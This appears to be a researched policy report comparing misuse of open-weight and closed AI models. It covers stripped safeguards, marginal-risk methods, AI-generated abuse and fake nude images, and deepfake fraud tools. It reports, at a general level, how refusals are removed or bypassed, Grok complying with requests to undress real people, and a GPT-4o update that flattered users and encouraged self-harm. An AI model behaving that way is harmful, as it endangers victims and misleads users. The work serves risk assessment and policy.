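# Misuse of open-weight AI by malicious actors: the most plausible harms, compared with misuse of closed models

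## What open-weight models are, and which controls end when they are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights, run the model and change it. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, runs only on computers that its developer controls or licenses. Customers use it through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model.

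People can use both open-weight and closed models for fraud, sexual abuse, propaganda, hacking or terrorism. A company that runs a closed model can notice this and act on it, at least sometimes, but a company that has published a model's weights mostly cannot. This difference matters much more for some harms than for others, because a criminal may already have a cheaper tool and a closed service may fail to stop the misuse anyway.

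### Open weights, open source and "decentralised" AI

Open-weight models are often called "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that lets people use, change and share it more or less as they like. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach conditions. Meta, for example, restricts the use of its Llama models and supplies code for running them but not for training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes seven degrees of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to unrestricted publication of weights, data and code.

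For misuse, the step from API access to downloadable weights matters far more than the other steps on that scale. Someone can adapt a model for fraud without knowing what its developer trained it on, and licence terms do little to stop them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly forbade it.

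Writers also call open AI "decentralised" because many people hold the weights, many different machines run them, and no central operator stands between the user and the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between running a model on a user's own computer, on a general cloud service, and through a dedicated inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol built so that no single party can control it. In a stronger sense, "decentralised AI" means a model that people run or train across many computers with different owners, so that nobody can switch the whole model off.

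How much control is lost depends partly on the hardware a model needs. Several prominent image generators run on a MacBook or even an iPhone, so no company is hosting them that could receive a complaint. The largest language models need hardware that few people own, so their users tend to rent it, and the data centre's owner can at least receive a takedown request.

### What open weights are good for

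A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient or customer records to anyone else. A small firm can take a model that cost another company hundreds of millions of dollars to train and fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen data. Speakers of less common languages benefit in particular, since large providers may see little business in serving them. Researchers have built an Irish-language model this way.

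Scientists cannot do some research on how models work internally without the weights. Closed providers also regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments done on them. Safety filters interfere with some legitimate studies too. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that needed a model without such filters because it simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech. Customers who hold a copy of a model can keep using it when the provider changes its rules or drops the product, and they do not have to accept one company's view of what a model may say. Defenders of computer networks can run a model on their own systems during an attack without waiting for an outside company.

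Some of these benefits are smaller than advocates suggest. Without the training data, researchers cannot use a model's weights to trace where a bias came from, and free models do not make the chip industry less concentrated. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight AI contributes economically, so they used estimates for open-source software in general. Still, the case for openness is serious. Policy is hard because the benefits and risks come from the same properties. For example, the same privacy protects both a hospital's records and a fraudster's.

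### Which controls survive publication

A closed provider can check its customers' identities before giving them access. For an open-weight model, such checks can at most control who first downloads the weights, because anyone who passes can share copies. Meta restricted access to the original LLaMA, but the weights leaked online in March 2023. A company that hosts an open-weight model can check its own customers, but they can get the model elsewhere.

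Refusals survive release because developers train them into the model's weights, but anyone with modest skill can remove them cheaply and share the altered copy. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models, jointly produced *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework describes safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release. This slightly overstates the loss, because the framework also recommends filtering dangerous material out of the training data, on the grounds that nobody can reactivate an ability the model never acquired. Filtering has had mixed results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which it greatly reduced a model's knowledge of risky biology, and another,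 on gpt-oss, in which it did not work. A user can also get around filtering by giving the model the missing documents.

Request filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them out.

Releasing a model's weights ends almost all monitoring by its developer. A closed provider can see patterns across thousands of requests that no single request would reveal, but the developer of an open-weight model sees nothing by default. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with inference providers, which know what models they are running, but this is not possible for a model on a private computer. Labelling also becomes less reliable. An API provider can add a hidden watermark to every image or text it delivers, but a person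 running the model at home can skip that step or remove the watermark. Developers are left with only indirect evidence, from abuse of comparable closed services and from altered versions that people post publicly.

Banning a user requires monitoring and an account. People who run an open-weight model themselves have no account to ban. An inference provider that hosts the model can ban its users, but they can still download the weights.

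The difference between closed and open-weight models is clearest when a developer needs to fix a fault, and OpenAI has released both kinds. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It can publish a corrected version, which honest users may adopt, but a malicious user whose copy already does what they want has no reason to switch.

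Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a released model from their sites. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to many casual misusers but not much of an obstacle to motivated ones, who can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

The closed provider's controls also have weaknesses. In the November 2025 update of the same report series, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, and researchers have used that access to undo refusal training. Monitoring also has to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones that look identical. A request to search for flaws in a program, for example, could come from an attacker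 or from a security engineer doing ordinary work. The closed provider's main advantage seems to be that it can still act after its controls fail. If it misses the first hundred requests, it can later notice the pattern, close the account and adjust the filter for everyone.

### Who misuses a model, and what they lack

Removing a model's controls helps only people who were held back by those controls and who lack something the model can supply. Developers tend to be vague about who these people are. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", often without definitions. Some policies described no actor at all. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely published nothing on the subject.

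Zhang proposes rating every hypothetical attacker on six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment and premises, money, and time. Each has four or five levels, tied where possible to real cases. The money scale runs from attacks like the 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms, which cost at most about $75, to programmes like that of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost roughly $900,000 in today's dollars, fall in between. Most terrorist plots are near the lower end. Of forty in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000.

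Applied loosely to four broad types of actor, the attributes suggest a picture like this:

| Actor | Usually lacks | What a model could supply | What holding the weights adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Knowledge, money, helpers | Explanations; finished text or images | No refusals and no account, if someone else has made a stripped copy |
| Criminal group | Knowledge of its targets, patience | Research on victims, convincing messages, help with code | A service that no provider can cut off |
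| Extremist organisation | Practical technical experience, equipment | Translation, propaganda, planning | No provider with records to hand to the police |
| State | Little except staff time | Speed and scale | Secrecy, and independence from foreign companies |

An attacker's prior knowledge matters most for judging what a model adds, because it determines what they need from the model. Zhang compares two invented attackers who would both pass for "moderately capable". One is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology, working alone over several months with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. The student already knows the subject, so a model that recites facts adds little, and the concern is a model that helps with planning. The other is a gang of five with at least $50,000, decent technical skills and about a week to spend. They know little about the company they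 mean to attack, so facts are what they would find valuable. A test that measures only how well a model answers questions would therefore help assess the risk from the gang but give a misleading picture of the risk from the student. The state row also needs qualifying, because even some states may lack more than staff time. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

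Skill with AI is the attribute that bears most directly on open weights. Zhang describes the student as having hardly any experience beyond consumer apps, which suggests they could not make much use of downloaded weights, yet rates them at the level of people who run their own models. This inconsistency may matter less than it appears, because Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result for many ordinary users to download. They add that the largest models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which for now concentrates the risk from those models among well-resourced actors.

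### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds to what would happen anyway, with search engines, older software and closed models all still available. Kapoor and colleagues gave the idea its most influential form in February 2024, as a procedure in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm exists without open models.
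3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the list and found six incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but they did not show that open models had made anything worse. A study might show, for example, that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not whether the same information was on Wikipedia.

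They worked through two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Attackers had used free tools to find software flaws for years, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Open image models, however, were much easier to use than Photoshop, users could tune them to a particular victim, and there were already documented victims.

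The judgement about software flaws is now dated, because it rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents (models connected to tools, carrying out a task over many steps) can find previously unknown flaws. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with advanced hacking ability, also came out in 2026. The procedure has held up better than that result, though its inventors acknowledged that it does not weigh risk against benefit and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

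The United States government took up the approach in July 2024, in a report for the president by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The report counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency found such risks hard to assess with the evidence then available, and recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them (NTIA, 2024). It also warned against taking the test to mean that the existence of one unsafe system makes it wise to distribute another.

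The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more guarded about marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues present it as one approach among others, describe it as complex in practice, and warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. They also estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, which makes the comparison with closed models much more urgent than it was in 2024.

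A small example shows how the arithmetic works. All the figures are invented, and count cases per year in one country.

| Harm (invented figures) | No AI | Closed models only | Open model released too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked sexual images of private individuals | 1,000 | 1,200 | 6,200 |
| Successful email fraud | 100,000 | 108,000 | 109,000 |

In this imaginary country, publishing the model's weights adds 5,000 cases of fake nude images and 1,000 cases of fraud. The closed image services refuse most requests to undress a real person, so people who wanted such pictures had no easy source until the open model appeared. Fraudsters were already getting what they needed from closed models, because a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks legitimate and passes the filters.

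If the baseline is instead a world without AI, AI as a whole has added 5,200 cases of the first harm and 9,000 of the second, which reverses their order. The earlier comparison suits a developer deciding whether to publish weights, while this one suits a government deciding how worried to be about AI and fraud. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also starts from a baseline without AI. It estimates the risk without language models, largely from historical frequencies, and then estimates what the models add.

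Percentages would have confused matters further. The open release raises image cases by more than 400 per cent and fraud by less than one per cent, but even a small percentage increase in a very common harm can mean a great many more victims. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a five per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a five per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

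### The moving baseline

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new open model raises some harm by four per cent over the previous level, and that developers accept any increase under five per cent. After ten releases, all of which pass the test, the harm has grown by 48 per cent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with older safety-critical industries, which judge risk against a stable baseline, and warns that total risk can rise undetected when the baseline shifts.

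Developers do not agree on which baseline to use when measuring marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that companies are inconsistent about which they mean. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, several companies' safety policies say they may weaken their own safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Google DeepMind's policy formally permits deployment decisions based on this kind of reasoning. The NTIA's third condition has the same difficulty, since it counts only what a future model adds to the weights already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations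 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open-weight release with the last a slippery slope.

The moving baseline still has some merit. When an equally capable open model is already in circulation, its copies will not disappear, so withholding a second one prevents very little. But this argument covers only a model that is no more dangerous than the first, and it is much weaker when the existing model is closed. The claim that a closed model can already do the same thing may be true on the day of release but false a year later, because the provider may have fixed the fault or withdrawn the model. The baseline then falls while the open copies remain in circulation.

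The more constructive reply keeps the marginal comparison but adds a ceiling on total risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) would have developers or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk before they measure what any one release adds. If the ceiling were 20 per cent above the original level, the fifth release in the invented series would exceed it. The report also notes that better defences can reduce the damage a given ability does, which makes the fifth step of the 2024 procedure a matter of policy.

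Hardly anyone has set such a ceiling. In the review of safety policies that covered Google DeepMind, every company scored below 25 per cent for stating its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify. Tse and colleagues, who want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, write that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

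## Sexual images of children and of real people: Stable Diffusion and Grok

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that turns a written description into a picture. Stability AI released it in 2022, the same year that OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a closed model with the same function.

People began modifying Stable Diffusion almost as soon as it was released. Civitai, a website for sharing modified image models, opened in November 2022, and the first version made to depict a celebrity appeared there that month. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined nearly 11,000 variants of Stable Diffusion on Civitai and Hugging Face. Fewer than 4 per cent had names that advertised a sexual purpose, and most of those named no real person. On Hugging Face, however, the variants with sexual names were downloaded more than 400,000 times a month, about 9 per cent of the total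 for the variants studied. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open image models as a step-change for images of child abuse, because it extended misuse to people without technical expertise.

### Why image models suit this misuse

An image generator produces the harmful image itself, and its user can see without any expertise whether it worked. A fraudster who gets a script from a language model still has to find a victim and talk them out of their money. The image only has to be convincing, so it matters little that open image models trail commercial ones by several months.

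Small add-on models made the problem much worse. Retraining a whole image model used to be expensive and hard to control, and few people did it before 2024. The newer method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, saved as a separate file that the user loads with the main model. Making an add-on that depicts a particular person takes a few dozen photographs, a good home computer and well under an hour. The file is small enough to share easily and works without an internet connection. Once someone with a little skill has made an add-on that depicts a particular woman, thousands of people with no skill can use it.

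Filtering the training data, which might keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a language model, is also less reliable for image models. They can combine concepts they learned separately, so a model may still be able to produce abuse images even if its developer removed all such images from the training data.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity legally permitted to view child sexual abuse images, which it assesses and gets taken off the internet. Its first study of AI images, in October 2023, covered one month on a single forum on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. The Decoder reported that analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images there, selected 11,108 as possibly criminal, and judged 2,978 of those illegal under British law.

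The later figures come from the charity's ordinary work of following up reports and searching for material, so they are not a continuation of the 2023 study.

| Realistic AI-generated abuse material found by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | – |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |

The 2024 figure for still images is calculated by subtraction from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which gives 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, 8,029 of them from 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 40 per cent more images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, using a slightly lower 2025 total of 4,512. The comparison is correct, but 2025 was a low year for still images, and the half-year figure is still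 below the 2024 total. If the pace holds, 2026 will end at around 12,600, well above both earlier years.

The sharp rise in videos is harder to explain away. Several open video models came out in 2025, and IWF analysts say that offenders started using them immediately and that some switched from still images. The IWF also warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Of the AI videos, 65 per cent fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the criminal videos that did not involve AI.

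AI-generated images still made up only about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF counted in 2025, according to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. But the count misses images that people keep on their own computers or share over encrypted connections, and the charity believes it sees only part of what exists.

The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders who make this material, because the models run locally and without moderation. Members of some dark-web forums warn each other against using cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, fearing that a company's records could identify them. Some forums ban people who try to use these services. The IWF gives no percentage of images made with open models, and its evidence comes largely from forums whose members care a great deal about anonymity, so less careful offenders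 may well behave differently.

One forum that analysts examined in December 2025 offered 202 models, some trained to reproduce identified victims of abuse, child actors or young athletes. The charity has found free add-on models trained on pictures of a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and strangers can still use these models to make new pictures of her as a child.

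Olivia is a real victim, whatever effect the images have on the people who view them. Some people argue that AI-generated images do less harm, or even give offenders a substitute for real ones, and cases like hers are a better answer to them than the survey evidence. The IWF says there is no evidence for substitution, and cites a Finnish survey of 5,171 people in which 37 per cent said they had sought contact with children after viewing abuse material. The survey is weak evidence about AI, because it covered abuse material in general and cannot establish causation. AI-generated images also make it harder to find children who need help, because many are so realistic that analysts can identify them as artificial only because they already know the child and know that the scene never happened.

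### Models of real people

The best study of the tools themselves is by Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute. They first collected every model on Civitai that its maker had tagged "Celebrity", which in practice meant that it depicted an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, downloaded almost 15 million times in total, and 80 per cent were small add-ons. The team then labelled by hand 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, from Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 made to depict a real person, 96 per cent depicted women.

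The problem quickly grew worse after Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. Real people were depicted by 29 per cent of Flux variants, compared with about 7 per cent of Stable Diffusion variants. By December 2024, 44 per cent of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. Flux produced better pictures, and people could adapt it cheaply. This is one of the few cases where the data appears to show the effect of a single open release, although the evidence is only a correlation and Civitai was growing anyway.

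About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one model, while one had uploaded 975. Tips from other users came to roughly $1,500 in total, so hardly anyone was doing it for that money. Not all of the targets were famous. One woman tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These numbers measure files and downloads, and a download might lead to no harmful images or to thousands. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and inferred sexual intent from tags and descriptions. Makers had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent "nude". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave makers a reason to avoid explicit tags, so the true share intended for sexual use could be much higher than the tags suggest. The study also missed anything people shared privately.

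Removing the models from public sites has only partly worked. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai said it would delete all models of identifiable people. The Oxford Internet Institute (2025) expected this to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models in the study. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face, whose rules forbid sexual content made without consent, took down some of the models after journalists complained.

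In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user with more than a dozen add-ons for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around American politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. Most of the users Transformer had identified the year before still seemed to have accounts.

Hugging Face also hosts apps that run open models on remote computers, so users don't need to download anything. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind nine of Hugging Face's leading image-editing apps with one plain request to undress a person in an artificial photograph, and seven complied. Although this sort of misuse involves open models, Hugging Face could stop it because the apps depend on its site.

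Platforms can reduce this misuse by moderating what they host. Civitai bans realistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed to produce them. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. This keeps such models away from casual visitors, but determined offenders go elsewhere, such as to the forum with 202 of them.

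### Grok on X

The largest known burst of sexualised AI images came from a closed model. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. X users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days the chatbot posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. Many showed women, and some showed children, whom users had asked Grok to undress.

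*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes two estimates, both published on 22 January, of how many sexualised images Grok made. The New York Times ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to identify images of women and one to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women, a figure it considered conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, found that about 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images were sexualised. From this it estimated a total of roughly three million, including images of men and children.

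The group's figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children, which many newspapers repeated, is an estimate based on 101 images in its sample. Because of sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The definition matters more than the sampling error, because the group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Its total therefore includes pictures that would not meet the IWF's legal test and should not be compared with the IWF's 6,310. In a separate analysis of about 20,000 images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2 per cent.

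Governments reacted within days. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The British regulator Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

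X made its first change on 8 January, limiting image generation on the network to some paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it blocked all users, including paying ones, from using the Grok account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis, but it still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app and website continued to generate sexual images in private. Indicator reported that the IWF had found sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 made with the app.

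X took eight days to make a partial fix and two weeks to make a better one, and it left two other routes open. These changes were not technically difficult, and X could have made them on 1 January or before it launched the feature.

### How the two routes compare

Grok probably produced more sexualised images of real people during those days than were made in any earlier episode. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The Grok images can be counted only because the chatbot posted them in public, whereas nobody can count what people have made with 15 million downloaded add-ons. The worst material on private computers is also far more extreme than a bikini picture. Publicity was also part of the harm on X, because a woman could find the altered picture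 under her own post, where people she knew could see it.

The offenders also seem to differ. Someone who asks Grok for a picture under their own account either does not think it is a crime or does not expect consequences. X can suspend that account and pass the records to the police, and TechSpot quotes a spokesperson saying it does both. A person running an open model at home leaves no such records. Image files sometimes contain traces of the software that made them, but people can remove these. The police therefore depend on what the offender does afterwards, such as sharing the pictures, paying for them or boasting about them on a forum that officers are watching.

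Misuse of Grok could be stopped at the source, unlike misuse of Stable Diffusion. But Grok still weakens the case that open image models carry a high marginal risk, because that case depends partly on closed services refusing requests to undress someone, and for two weeks one of the largest did not refuse. During that time, casual users had little reason to use an open model. Committed offenders still had reason to, because they wanted privacy and explicit material that a company might report. The case for marginal risk therefore looks fairly secure for child abuse images, but for fake nudes of adults it depends heavily on how closed providers behave.

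### How well documented the harm is

This is arguably the best-documented harm of open models. An add-on file named after an actress shows both the tool and the target, whereas a phishing email usually carries no sign of which model wrote it. Offenders discuss their software on forums that analysts can read, and many victims are known. Twenty girls aged 11 to 17 came forward in a Spanish case in 2023 after boys had used "nudifying" apps on their photographs. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 per cent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

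The amount of harm is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues write that such abuse is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. School surveys do not usually establish whether an app ran an open or a closed model. The IWF and the British helpline Childline say that 420 children reported faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, but CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these may have involved ordinary photo editing. The evidence supports the claim that the harm is real and that open models are a major tool for it, but nobody knows how many victims there would have been without them.

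### Laws against the tool

Most laws in this area deal with the image. In the United States and Britain it is illegal to share sexual images of someone without their consent. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove synthetic sexual material, according to a summary on jitendra.co of WIRED's reporting. Ofcom (2026) told technology companies in September that they had weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. These rules can help a victim once a picture is on a large site, but they don't address the model on someone's computer or pictures that never leave it.

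Britain has gone furthest in banning the generators themselves. In February 2025 the government announced a new offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an AI generator of child abuse images. By October 2026 the ban was law, with up to five years in prison for developing such a model, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Because the offence includes possession, it covers a model that someone keeps at home and never shares, but police still have to find it, which usually means they already suspect its owner. The offence should be most useful against people who distribute such models, and as an extra charge when officers seize a computer for another reason. It does not seem to cover a general image model that somebody could adapt to make such images but has not.

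Transformer reported in June 2026 that neither Britain nor the United States yet had a ban in force on distributing tools for making fake nudes of adults, although Britain had passed one that it had not yet implemented.

American law is also weaker on child abuse generators. The IWF reported in March 2026 that no federal statute explicitly bans them. Prosecutors can use child abuse laws against someone who produces an image of a real child, and obscenity laws against someone who produces a wholly artificial one. But a federal district court has found that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material, which would make people who keep such material to themselves the hardest to prosecute as well as the hardest to detect.

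In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a broader rule, a ban on AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, due to apply from 2 December. According to AI Forensics, the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use, which could include general-purpose image editors as well as dedicated "nudify" apps. Its effect on open models will depend largely on whether regulators accept a safeguard that the user can delete. Rejecting such safeguards would make it hard to offer open image models in Europe, while accepting them would leave the ban aimed mainly at apps and websites. In either case, the ban would not affect the copies of Stable Diffusion and Flux that people have already downloaded.

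## Fraud with cloned voices and swapped faces

The most lucrative online frauds take weeks. In romance baiting, often called "pig butchering", a stranger wins the victim's trust online and persuades them to invest in cryptocurrency through an app the criminals control. The app shows large profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees and then disappear.

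Much of this fraud comes from scam compounds, closed sites in Southeast Asia where mostly Chinese criminal groups have hundreds of thousands of people working. Many of the workers answered fake job adverts and cannot leave. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) reports nearly 80 nationalities among these trafficked workers, and describes similar centres in the Middle East, Central America and West Africa.

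### Where AI enters a fraud

Scammers need little AI to find victims. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a study by the research group C4ADS with the Associated Press, examined software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. Much of it is ordinary marketing software that checks which phone numbers have WhatsApp or Telegram accounts, opens social media accounts in bulk, messages many people at once and records whether a colleague has already approached a target.

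Language models help more with the conversation itself, by translating messages in both directions, suggesting replies and helping a worker stay in character. Fortune (2025) quotes Ling Li, co-author of a book on the compounds, who says that in some of them AI already writes and sends the opening messages. She expects it to take over later steps too. INTERPOL describes AI agents that plan and carry out entire fraud schemes, but the steps it lists include breaking into systems and calculating a ransom, which are closer to hacking and extortion than to romance baiting. Both open and closed language models can translate messages and chat with victims.

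A criminal needs a recording of a voice to clone it. INTERPOL, citing the security company Group-IB, says ten seconds is enough, which a clip on social media can easily supply. The criminal can then pose as a relative in trouble, or as a chief executive who wants an urgent payment made. Both commercial services and free tools offer voice cloning, but a commercial service can ask for proof that the speaker agreed. daily.dev's *Real-Time Audio Deepfake Tech Is Here* summarises a demonstration in which the security company NCC Group cloned voices live, using open-source tools on laptops with entry-level graphics chips, and fooled the people it called.

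Open models seem to matter most for live video. The software has to alter every frame as it arrives, so it helps to run the model on the caller's own machine. Free programs have done this for years. In August 2024 Deep-Live-Cam, which needs only one photograph of the person being imitated, briefly topped GitHub's list of trending projects. Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub* identifies the model inside it as "inswapper".

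### Haotian AI: an open model with a help desk

The same model turned up in Haotian AI, a program that its makers market to scammers. The program replaces the user's face with someone else's during calls on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes how a journalist obtained it, and Chongluadao's *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), a translation of the investigation, goes through the purchase step by step.

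The seller first asked for proof that the buyer had a good gaming computer. A technician then took control of the machine remotely, switched off its firewall and other protections, and had the program running within minutes. The journalist paid $1,998 for a year's use and $498 for a custom face, sent nine selfies, and had a working copy of his own face the same day.

The first test, in a dim hotel room, went badly, with the journalist's face stretched over the face of a man with a different build. The second, on a gaming laptop in a Starbucks, worked well because the man using it looked somewhat more like the journalist, though the image still warped when he spread his fingers in front of his face. Software may be easier to fool than people. In research from 2025, a detection program called Xception correctly classified about 89 per cent of control samples but accepted almost all of Haotian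 AI's fakes as genuine.

Tom Cross of the security company GetReal examined Haotian AI's files and found inswapper along with other common AI libraries. 404 Media concluded that the program is probably repackaged open-source tools. Cross's finding is direct evidence that the program includes inswapper, but it doesn't show how much the sellers added. InsightFace, which develops inswapper, allows only research use of the free version and told 404 Media that it cannot control what anonymous people do with public code.

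Haotian AI's buyers are mostly paying for service. Its staff install the program, prepare the faces and answer questions on Telegram. A skilled person could probably assemble something similar from free parts, but many scammers are not skilled with computers.

The business does not look very large. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that just over $4 million had flowed into Haotian AI's wallets since October 2023. At the journalist's price, that would buy about 1,600 one-year licences with one custom face each. Chainalysis may have missed some wallets, several workers can share a copy, and compounds also use free programs, rival products and their own tools. Even so, live face swapping seems to be done by specialists in an industry with hundreds of thousands of workers.

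### GPT-4 in a scammer's chat window

Scammers appear content with mainstream services for text. Di Girolamo's team analysed the code of KT Smart Translation, a program for chatting across 14 social media platforms. It translates through Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the South Korean service Papago, which together cover more than 100 languages. It can also translate chat logs into Chinese so managers can read what their workers are telling victims.

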